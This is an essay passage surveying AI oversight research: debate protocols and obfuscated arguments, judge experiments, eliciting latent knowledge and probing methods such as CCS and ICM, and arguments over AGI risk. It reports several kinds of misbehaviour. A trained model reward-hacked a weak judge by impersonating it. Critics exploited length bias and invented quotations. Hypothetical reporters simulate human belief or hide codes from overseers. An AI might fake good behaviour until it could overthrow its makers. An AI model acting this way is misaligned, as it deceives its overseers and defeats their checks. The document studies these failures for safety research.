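In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) returned to arguments too long to write out, and gave Alice and Bob different jobs. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely the subclaims are to be true, and doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks Bob got wrong, says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim. In the last round, a human judges the claim that remains.

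Alice scores points by predicting which way Bob is wrong. Suppose Bob gives the last claim a probability of 0.7 and Alice says this is too low. She gains 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 if the human judges the claim true and loses 0.7 if the human judges it false. If the claims Bob rates at 0.7 are true 70% of the time, her average gain is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. The earlier rounds don't involve a human, and Alice scores in them by showing that Bob's new probabilities don't fit those he gave in the previous round. Later rounds are worth more, so an honest Alice can more than make up for early losses once Bob contradicts himself.

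These rules let Bob doubt a conclusion without saying what is wrong with it. Suppose he gives each of the 1,000 steps a 0.999 probability of being correct. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are correct is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. (This is only a rough intuition, because in the protocol Bob gives a probability for each combination of true and false subclaims instead of multiplying.) If Bob is sure that exactly one step is wrong, he can keep the same ratings and put the chance that all the steps are correct at zero. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so whichever step she picks is almost certainly correct. Bob's rating for that step is then off by only 0.001, and she gains almost nothing.

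Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any strategy Alice adopts, there is a Bob who needs only moderately more computation than she does and whose probabilities she can't, on average, distinguish from the truth. The proof constructs this Bob by correcting his probabilities whenever Alice could exploit them, and shows that he soon needs no more corrections. Nobody could run this construction, since each correction requires the true answers, so training would still have to find such a Bob. His work also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims he rates at once, so Alice would have to split a 1,000-step argument over several rounds.

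However, Bob can give the same ratings when all 1,000 steps are correct. Alice would then be right about everything and still gain only 0.001 by challenging any one of them. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that an honest Alice has a stable argument. An argument is *ρ*-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability *ρ* × *ε* of changing whenever each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of differing from what Alice says.

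For example, suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and Alice concludes that most studies do. Overturning her conclusion means discrediting a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. Someone who discredits a random quarter of the favourable studies will always overturn it, but each of those studies has only a 25% chance of being picked, so *ρ* is 1/0.25 = 4. In an argument that fails if any of its 1,000 steps is wrong, *ρ* is 1,000, because one error placed at random is enough and each step has only a 0.1% chance of containing it.

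Bob can beat Alice on average if she lies, whether or not her argument is stable, but she also loses if she tells the truth and has only an unstable argument. The protocol is therefore safe in the dilemma Barnes and Christiano described, but only because it rejects long, fragile arguments whether or not they are correct.

### Barnes's response

In June 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving summarised the work in an Alignment Forum post, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, and Barnes replied in the comments. She was "really impressed by the technical work", but didn't think people should change their minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also called the paper's title "a bit misleading" and believed it was going to change.

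She thought that ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated had always been an easy way to stay safe, and that the hard part was accepting the honest arguments that look the same. She didn't think the new protocol solved the examples in the 2020 post. She considered stability a strong requirement because it excludes any argument in which errors can add up, such as a proof that needs every step to be right.

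Irving answered "I agree with this!" and then discussed the experiments he hoped to run. The summary had already included the caveat that the work didn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments. Jacob Pfau, who has written with Irving, disagreed. He thought that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments would learn something important from a proof that the problem affects only the protocol's ability to accept correct arguments. Barnes replied that she had always seen it that way.

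She saw two reasons for hope. Obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, perhaps because debaters can usually find a short, stable argument for anything they know. Or someone might design a protocol that detects when the debaters understand an argument well enough to find a flaw if there were one. Prover-estimator debate can't do that. Brown-Cohen and Irving had shown that stable arguments exist when there are enough independent pieces of evidence, but a judge would still have to know that the evidence is independent.

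The July 2026 version of the paper keeps the title that Barnes disliked, although its abstract claims only to "mitigate" the problem "under certain stability assumptions". More seriously, a footnote reports that the main theorem in an earlier version was wrong, because the definition of stability limited the probability of each subclaim given others instead of the probability of each subclaim by itself. The computer scientists Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake and became co-authors. None of the 17 comments on the 2025 summary mentions the mistake, so public discussion with the objection's best-known proponent was not enough to check the answer.

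### The cost of checking a fragile argument

Chen, Li, Xun and Brown-Cohen later found a simpler game, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can win by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, or he can pick a subclaim at random to pursue. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim. If fewer than half of them do, she must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66, and Bob has about a one-in-four chance of picking one of those. If she says that 50 of the 99 support it, one error would change the result and Bob would have to check all 50, so the rules don't let her rely on that argument.

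With the right sampling probabilities, Bob has at least a 1/*ρ* chance per round of continuing to follow a lie, so he catches Alice with probability at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ in a debate of *d* rounds. Repeating the debate somewhat more than *ρ*ᵈ times makes him very likely to catch her. This guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate because a single honest strategy works against every dishonest Alice on every question. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's and wins only on average over many questions.

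Li and colleagues also proved that if the only way to learn what a human would judge is to ask, no protocol of this kind can work with fewer than about *ρ*ᵈ questions. Splitting the 1,000-step argument therefore doesn't help. Each time Alice divides the argument into two halves that must both be right, *ρ* is 2. She has to divide it ten times to reach single steps, and 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so Bob and the judge need about as many questions as there are steps. In this model, this limit is very close to the one Barnes and Christiano described in 2020, when they said that people could trust only arguments in which a random search would find the flaw.

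Li and colleagues point to two possible ways around it. A protocol might use the fact that Bob can solve the same problems as Alice, which resembles Barnes's second hope, or it might use something about human judgement beyond the answers to individual questions. They list new mathematical research among the things AI can now do, but don't credit any AI with help on their proofs.

In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), Chen, Kalai and Xi object that debate needs two equally capable AI systems, one of them truthful, and they propose protocols that use only one. Irving had accepted the need for equal capability in the 2025 comments, where he said that a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against. The single-AI protocols work when the result stays the same even if a small fraction of the human judgements are wrong, or when the source of answers has a special algebraic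 structure. The paper cites an earlier proof that such protocols can't work for every computation, because if a result depends on every answer, a checker would have to check every answer. Removing the second debater therefore doesn't solve the problem with the 1,000-step argument either.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved that a human judge can settle a question by reading log₂ *s* + 3 bits, where *s* is the number of logic gates in a circuit that answers it. For a circuit with a million gates, that is about 23 bits. But the proof limits only the judge's time. It gives both debaters unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the flaw and obfuscation never arises.

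Researchers have therefore repaired debate for stable arguments and for those short enough to write out. The objection still holds for long, fragile arguments. Irving agrees that this limitation is real, and the work continues. Nobody knows how much of an AI's knowledge depends on arguments of this kind.

### Judges who make mistakes

Even if Bob finds the flaw, the judge may not believe him. The proofs mostly avoid this problem by treating human judgement as the standard of truth. In the 2025 comments, Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people were systematically biased, for instance towards believing pleasant claims. Irving called this "a big issue" and said a better protocol might handle some kinds of systematic error.

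In early experiments, Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns didn't significantly help people answer questions about short stories. The next year Michael and colleagues found that debate did help on the same set of questions. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) report in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that the 2023 team credited longer debates and judges who could ask questions but couldn't read the story at all. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also hid the story from the judge and found that more persuasive AI debaters led to more accurate verdicts. But when Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used tasks in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the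 earlier gains may have come from debaters quoting a text that the judge couldn't read.

The usual comparison, with consultancy, also made debate look better than it was. In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the early experiments assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that the AI judge in one study believed the consultant about 90% of the time. His own team trained a better-calibrated judge and still found that judges became more accurate with stronger debaters but not with stronger consultants.

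In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) made consultancy a fairer comparison for debate by letting the AI defend the answer it had chosen. In their version of debate, a second AI then says whether it agrees and why. The table shows how much adding the second AI changed a weaker judge's score on a scale of 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

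| Debater | Judge | Task | Change compared with consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. This pattern is plausible but not established, because they tested only five pairs of models. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, which fits poorly with a theory that depends on many rounds. However, the critic was free to agree, and they didn't train any of the models to win.

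Training makes the judge's mistakes matter more, because the debaters learn to exploit them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to win approval for wrong answers. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or another participant. When they trained a critic alongside the model, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two baselines, and accuracy didn't collapse afterwards.

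The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs its criticisms grew longer until it won almost every debate, because the judge was biased toward long answers. The researchers stopped this by limiting criticisms to between 50 and 150 words, although they acknowledge that the limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. When they weakened the judge on purpose, the critic invented quotations and the judge often accepted them as real. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

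Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific subjects, choosing judges so that about half started with a false belief. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas consultancy made no significant difference. When groups of judges cast weighted votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. The results for AI judges were more mixed than the title suggests. In one test, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

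Random guessing between the two options would be right 50% of the time, so 57.6% is a low score for a method meant to supervise AI systems more capable than people. Barnes had suggested a more demanding test in 2025. She wanted well-trained judges to engage deeply with each question, and researchers to ask whether debate gives the right answer very reliably, not just whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

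In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetoric could sway people's verdicts. They generated debates about detective stories and rewrote one side to use jargon, extra length, fallacies or a misleading first impression. Among 369 participants, these changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), though no single technique had a significant effect. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric might have a smaller effect. They also rewrote the correct side as often as the wrong one, so the result does not show that dishonest debaters have an advantage.

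Defenders of debate accept the objection that judges make mistakes and have changed their methods in response, for example by adding word limits and voting, but judges can still be fooled.

These experiments provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments. Carro and colleagues gave each debater three turns of at most 100 words, too few for a 1,000-step argument. Anthropic's version of debate, described in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, dropped the tree of claims and subclaims, so some questions would take enormous resources to settle or could not be settled at all. Irving said in 2025 that experiments since the original proposal had been too weak to detect the problem, and that he hoped to build datasets designed to test for it.

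## Eliciting latent knowledge: a problem posed through its own counterexamples, from 2021

Debate and amplification are both meant to help people judge work that they couldn't judge alone. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ARC's first technical report, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) argued that a problem would remain even if both methods worked as well as anyone hoped. An AI may learn facts that people couldn't feasibly discover, even with AI assistants, and nobody knows how to train it to report them. They described a series of possible solutions and gave their own objection to each.

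### The diamond and the camera

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with machinery too complicated for its owner to run, so an AI runs it. The AI's predictor takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI looks for actions whose video they would rate highly. Some of these actions stop a robber, but others, which get the same rating, let the robber leave with the diamond while the camera shows a fake.

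The predictor can predict what the camera will show after the swap only if its calculations somehow reflect the swap. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered adding a second output, the reporter, which reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Engineers can train the reporter only on scenes that people fully understand. For instance, they might let a weaker AI run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious, and hope that the reporter still answers honestly when a stronger AI takes over.

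Training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator puts what the predictor has inferred into human terms. The human simulator answers with what it predicts a person would believe after watching the video.

| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
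| A robber takes it in plain view | No | No | Yes |
| A robber takes it and fakes the picture | No | Yes | No |

The reporters differ only on the last row, which the training data leave out because nobody could label it correctly, so both get the same training score. If the people labelling the scenes make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it repeats them. More cameras would help until the AI found a way to fool them all, and Christiano and colleagues did not want to depend on an arms race against their own AI.

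### Builder and breaker

ARC studied the problem as a game. A builder proposes a way of training the reporter. A breaker then describes a possible world in which that training would produce a bad reporter, including how the predictor works and what the bad reporter does. The bad reporter's answer must be clearly wrong, and the predictor must clearly have the information needed for a better one. If the builder can't show that the scenario is inconsistent or implausible, the breaker wins and the builder has to propose something else.

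The scenario can be unlikely. Christiano and colleagues usually assumed that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a web of variables linked by probabilities. They didn't expect a real AI to reason this way, but thought that a good method should still work if it did. They insisted on the worst case because a method that works on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, when nobody has time to invent another. The game is also fast because two people can test many ideas on paper in the time it takes to program one. But a method that fails in the game could still work on every AI that anyone builds.

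In one round, the builder suggests having a person operate the vault, try to fool human observers, and then label the scenes truthfully. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9. An observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing, and believes the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates the observer contradicts the operator's label and loses points, while the direct translator gets the answer right.

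The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a more thorough person, one who checks all 100 flaws. This reporter's answers match the operator's labels at least as often as the direct translator's do. When the AI later attacks the camera using a fact about transistors that no human knows, the reporter still reports that all is well. AI assistants could teach the operator more physics, but then the reporter could imitate the better-informed operator. The assistants might also never catch up, because the automatic adjustments that train a neural network may find useful patterns with far less computation than it takes to explain them. ARC wanted a method that adds only a little to the cost of training the AI.

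In another round, the builder keeps the data the same but penalises reporters that need too much of the predictor's calculation. A human simulator needs the predicted video, which comes at the very end of that calculation, whereas the direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the diamond's location.

To defeat this, the breaker imagines a robber who rigs the camera to always show a diamond, and only then decides whether to steal the real one. The rigged camera settles what people will believe before it is settled what will happen to the diamond. A reporter that stops as soon as it can work out either what people will believe or what will happen will therefore finish sooner than an honest reporter, and will say that the diamond is safe. Training could select this reporter if the shortcut ever saved time on the training scenes.

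Penalising complicated reporters fails because the human simulator needs only a fixed-size model of a person, while the direct translator may have to grow with the predictor and could become the more complicated of the two. Christiano and colleagues were less sure that penalising computing time fails, and left open whether a clever choice of training data could make it work. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists that works even in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

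### 197 attempts at a solution

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new proposals. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that ARC considered 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and paid eight of those people a total of $70,000. ARC received 197 proposals in all, according to *ELK prize results*, and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

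A proposal could win a prize without solving the problem, but it had to overcome every counterexample ARC had published so far. ARC answered each winning approach with another counterexample.

| Prize-winning approach | ARC's counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward the reporter when its answers help a second AI | The reporter can hide a code in details that nobody can check |
| Penalise sudden changes in the reporter's answers | A small change inside the predictor may stand for a large change in the world |
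| Limit how much of the predictor the reporter can read | It may take less reading to find out what people will believe than what is true |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it | The shortest summary may be one that describes only what people would believe |
| Use the reporter to alter the predictor's state, then check whether its other answers still make sense | The reporter can recognise the alteration and make up answers that fit |
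| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | A predictor may begin to work in a new way, and imitating a person may then be the easiest way to cover it |

The first approach had the most winners, including Karnofsky, who had proposed tool AI ten years earlier. In *ELK contest submission*, Krakovna, Varma and Kumar require the AI to make its predictions from the reporter's answers. A human simulator would leave out whatever a person couldn't notice, which would make the predictions worse. But a reporter could encode the missing information in its choice of words. Restricting it to short answers and checking them for consistency makes this harder. The reporter could still encode information in its answers about things that can't be checked against the camera, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

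ARC admitted that such a code might not be feasible, and called this counterexample "a substantive additional pessimistic assumption about the world". One entrant replied in *elk sub note taking in internal rollouts* that if developers trained several agents this way, the agents would probably all settle on the ordinary human meanings. This forecast about what training usually does may well be true, but the breaker needs only one plausible exception.

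Sam Marks won a prize for the second approach. Suppose a robber covers the camera with a picture of the untouched room, and does it faster at each attempt. On the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames, so a viewer doesn't see it happen. A direct translator treats the ninth and tenth attempts alike because they are almost identical, but the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe", and a penalty on sudden changes would catch it. ARC objected that a predictor might represent the world as sentences. Inserting the word "not" would then barely alter the predictor's internal state but would greatly change the situation it describes, so an honest reporter would also have to change its answers suddenly.

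ARC said that several entries contained tricks or counterexamples it hadn't seen before, but most explored ideas it had already considered. The winning entries overcame the original counterexamples, and some left ARC relying on less plausible ones. ARC wasn't sure that the bad reporter it described for the compression approach could run in a reasonable time. No entry ruled out the human simulator in the worst case. ARC continued working on the problem in a different way, and later wrote on its blog that a question about formal reasoning was central to its approach, which became part of its plan to explain neural networks.

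### Looking for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues set aside the worst case and worked on the problem in existing language models in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a pattern in a model's internal activity that behaves as truth should, for example by giving a statement and its negation opposite truth values. It learns without being given correct answers, so in principle it has no human judgements to imitate.

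CCS turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model reads both, and the researchers record its internal activity as a list of numbers for each. They subtract the average of all the "Yes" lists from every "Yes" list, and do the same for "No", so that the final word itself doesn't dominate. Then they train a probe, a simple formula that weights and adds the numbers and converts the sum into a probability that the statement is true. Call the two probabilities *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No". Training adjusts the weights to make this loss as small as possible, on average, over all the questions:

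loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

The first term penalizes inconsistency. If the probe gives "Yes" a 90% chance of being true, it should give "No" a 10% chance, and the term is then zero. With this term alone, the probe could answer 50% to everything. The second term prevents this by rewarding confidence, since it is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero.

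| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The first and last rows contain opposite answers but have the same loss, so CCS doesn't determine which end of its scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored it on whichever reading was more accurate.

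On ten sets of questions, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct answers. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with wrongly answered questions. One model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when asked directly, while CCS stayed above 80%. However, a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format, rather than the false answers, may have caused the drop. Burns and colleagues had no models that actively lied, and suggested testing CCS on such models in future.

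### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

Burns and colleagues had argued that few features of a language model would be as consistent as truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the loss Burns and colleagues used can't single out truth. Vikrant Varma had co-written the prize entry that routed predictions through the reporter, and Rohin Shah, another co-author of the 2023 paper, had advised on it.

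The proof is short. Let *h* be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. Suppose a probe gives *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. The consistency term is [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = [*h* − *h*]² = 0. One of the two probabilities is always 0, so the confidence term is also 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, even though in this example it only reports whether the number of letters is even. A second theorem, which covers less confident probes, shows that for any probe and any set of answers, another probe gives those answers with the same loss (under a slightly corrected version of the formula).

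The theorems don't show that training would find such a probe, or that a formula as simple as the one in CCS could express it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which a model had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with either "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word perfectly.

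A real data set wouldn't have "Banana" inserted into it, so the next test added a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice. The probes learned to report her opinion instead of classifying the review. This mistake is less surprising because the prompt also said that Alice was an expert whom everyone copied. In a subtler test, the prompt showed Alice deliberately misclassifying companies because she dislikes capitalism, and then asked about a new text on which she had given no opinion. When the text was about a company, nearly half the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting weights. Simpler methods, such as taking the direction in which the activity varies most, mostly avoided this error.

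Probes trained on correct answers worked well in all these experiments, so CCS was missing information that was present. Farquhar and colleagues expected later methods to have the same problem. A model can predict internet text better if it keeps track of what many different people believe, and each person's beliefs can be about as consistent as the truth. Burns had suggested that there would be only a few truth-like features, which people could list and check one by one, but Farquhar and colleagues thought there would be far too many for that.

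This is close to the human simulator problem. In both cases the training signal fits the truth and also somebody's opinion. Removing human labels stops a probe from learning to copy the labellers, but the model has already learned about human opinions from its training text.

### Models trained to give wrong answers

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built much of the test that Burns and colleagues had lacked. They trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and wrongly, according to a rule, when it mentioned Bob. In addition problems, for example, a model given a Bob prompt accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high. They then trained probes on easy questions that mentioned Alice and tested them on hard questions that mentioned Bob, where the model's own answers were unreliable.

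Each probe's score was the share it closed of the gap between a probe trained to predict Bob's wrong answers and a probe trained on the truth. The best probe, which learned from correct labels on contrast pairs, closed 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts, and 75% when the questions were also harder than those it had trained on. CCS closed 54% in the harder test, but only 15% when it trained on Alice and Bob examples together, as its inventors intended. That fits the critique, since the mixed data gave the probe something other than truth to find.

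The 75% result supports the simplest idea in ARC's report, which is to train on easy questions and hope for honesty on hard ones. It doesn't answer ARC's counterexample, because ARC was worried about a predictor whose knowledge has no simple translation into human terms. These models had learned ordinary facts before being taught Bob's rule, and the researchers knew all the answers. Mallen and colleagues also tried raising an alarm without working out the right answer. Their detector learned what the model's activity looks like on Alice's easy questions and flagged anything unusual. It scored 0.95 at telling Bob's hard questions from Alice's, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

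### Repairs and new failures

In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) tried to repair CCS. They sorted the contrast pairs into clusters and subtracted each cluster's average, so that a distraction shared by a whole cluster, such as "Banana", would cancel out.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), a team from Anthropic and elsewhere that included Burns, proposed a more ambitious fix in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. They acknowledged the critique and said they had dealt with it by adding a second requirement. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for true-or-false labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can predict from one another. For instance, given that "honesty is more harmless than lying" is labeled true, the model should easily predict the label for "writing correct code is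 more harmless than hacking unit tests". The researchers then train the model on the labels it has produced.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on existing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct answers) |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct answers) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's judgement of each pair) |

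ICM was also about 80% accurate at guessing whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, compared with 60% for people. Wen and colleagues used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. Another Anthropic reward model scored this assistant as highly, on average, as one trained on the company's usual human labels. It was better at chat and safety and worse at maths and coding.

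But labels that record Alice's opinion would also predict each other, so the new requirement doesn't exclude the distractions that made CCS fail. The method finds whichever concept is most salient to the model. Wen and colleagues showed a related limit using a made-up preference for poems that mention the sun. The model could not have inferred this preference, and ICM did no better than chance.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argued that most earlier tests had been too easy. One co-author, Fabien Roger, had criticised CCS in 2023 and had also worked on ICM. The team tested CCS, probes trained on easy questions, several combinations of methods, and a method related to ICM that uses less compute and repeatedly relabels its own examples. They did not test ICM itself or any other method that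 retrains the model.

Their first challenge repeated the Alice experiment on maths problems. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense of a solution lowered it by less than 2. The researchers also wanted the methods to sort politicians' statements by factual accuracy, but nearly every method sorted them by political leaning. Only some ensembles, which combine many probes, avoided this.

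The second challenge was unbalanced data. Someone looking for malicious code will have mostly harmless examples, and may have no malicious ones. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, every method but one scored 0.75 or less at telling safe commands from malicious ones, where 0.5 is chance. The exception was a probe trained to detect truth using only statements that compare two numbers. It scored 0.87 with a large Llama model and 0.67 with a small one.

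The third challenge mixed maths solutions with political opinions, which have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics. On a measure where 50% means equal confidence in both, every method scored under 60%.

Canavan and colleagues hoped to solve these problems with ensembles, or by combining easy labelled questions with hard unlabelled ones. Both helped in some cases, but neither did so reliably. They also tried the clustering repair in preliminary tests, and it didn't change their conclusions. So the objection to CCS has held up against the repairs researchers have tested, and the forecast that newer methods would share the problem has been right so far. Researchers now design tests around the objection and have moved on to better methods, some already useful, but they can't yet guarantee that a method has found the truth and not something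 that resembles it.

A developer might not notice the difference. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using such a method to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways that people would miss. With no correct labels to check it against, the method could fail for a long time before anyone found out. They also left out AI systems that deliberately interfere with attempts to read their knowledge. ARC's original counterexample remains untested because researchers would need a predictor that understands things people don't, and an independent way to tell when its reporter is wrong.

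## Objections aimed at every proposal at once, 2022 to 2026

ARC had to invent a new counterexample for each attempt at eliciting latent knowledge, but Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to all current methods at once in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which he published in June 2022 as 43 numbered points. He expected the first powerful AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people) to kill everyone. His complaint was that researchers were short of time and would get only one try. He thought alignment was possible, and guessed that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. He would also have settled for a powerful AGI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

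The next month his colleague Soares (2022) reviewed the field's plans one by one in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He thought most of them avoided a problem he had described in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) and called the sharp left turn. He expects that an AI's abilities will at some point begin to carry over to almost any task, while whatever had kept its behaviour in line will not. In the case of ELK, the AI might start to think in concepts that the reporter can't read. A reporter capable enough to keep up would have gone through the same change, so developers would need a reason to trust the reporter.

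Soares wrote most of the essay as dialogues with imaginary versions of other researchers, and warned that he had probably misrepresented them. He showed a few of the dialogues to the researchers they portrayed, but skipped the rest because waiting for comments had delayed him. One exchange, with Stuart Armstrong, used real quotations. Armstrong wanted an AI's goals to update whenever its understanding of the world did, and had started with image classifiers that ask a person about ambiguous pictures, such as a smiling face with "SAD" written on it. Soares answered that this work was worth doing but revealed little about how to make an AGI pursue any chosen goal.

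Yudkowsky's list got two detailed replies that summer. Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements, with the disagreements "mostly stated without argument". In August, eight researchers at DeepMind went through the list for *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022). They found that people often agreed with a point as stated but disagreed about how much danger followed from it, and the researchers wished they had scored the two separately. Another researcher commented under Christiano's post that they had privately written a similar list of disagreements. Yudkowsky asked "Why privately?!" and wondered whether people were afraid to disagree with him until Christiano did.

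### No second try

Developers can safely train an AI only while it is too weak to do great harm. Yudkowsky argued that whatever makes the AI safe must carry over to conditions in which it could kill everyone, and must work the first time, because nobody would survive to correct a failure. Practice on weak systems may not help, since some problems don't arise in them. For example, an AI might not seriously consider overthrowing its makers until it expects to succeed. Researchers could stage a fake opportunity earlier and train the AI not to take it, but Yudkowsky expected this to produce fixes that would fail in a much smarter system.

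Christiano agreed that developers have to get alignment right on the first try that matters, but he argued that they can learn from failures before then. For instance, they can build small models of alignment failures and see whether their interpretability tools meet a standard set in advance. He also thought developers don't have to jump from weak systems to dangerous ones all at once, because they can keep training an AI as it gradually becomes more capable.

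Yudkowsky had warned that once an AI can fake good behaviour, researchers may not see the problems that come after. Christiano replied that if they can't solve the faking problem, the later ones make no difference, and if they can, they will be able to study the rest. Their positions were closer than they sounded, because Yudkowsky had already said that researchers could try to bring late problems out early, though he doubted that they would foresee all the dangerous ones.

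One member of the DeepMind team asked why safety has to carry over to dangerous conditions when developers could train the AI under those conditions. Yudkowsky had already given an answer in his list: the first mistake under those conditions could leave no chance to try again.

Soares had a different answer to the idea of gradual training, which assumes that an AI's abilities come from training, so that each step can improve its abilities and goals together. He argued that an AI might instead gain most of its abilities by working things out for itself, and that nothing in that process would improve its goals. In the same way, people owe much of what they can do today to culture and textbooks, and little to recent changes in their genes.

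### Good behaviour and good values

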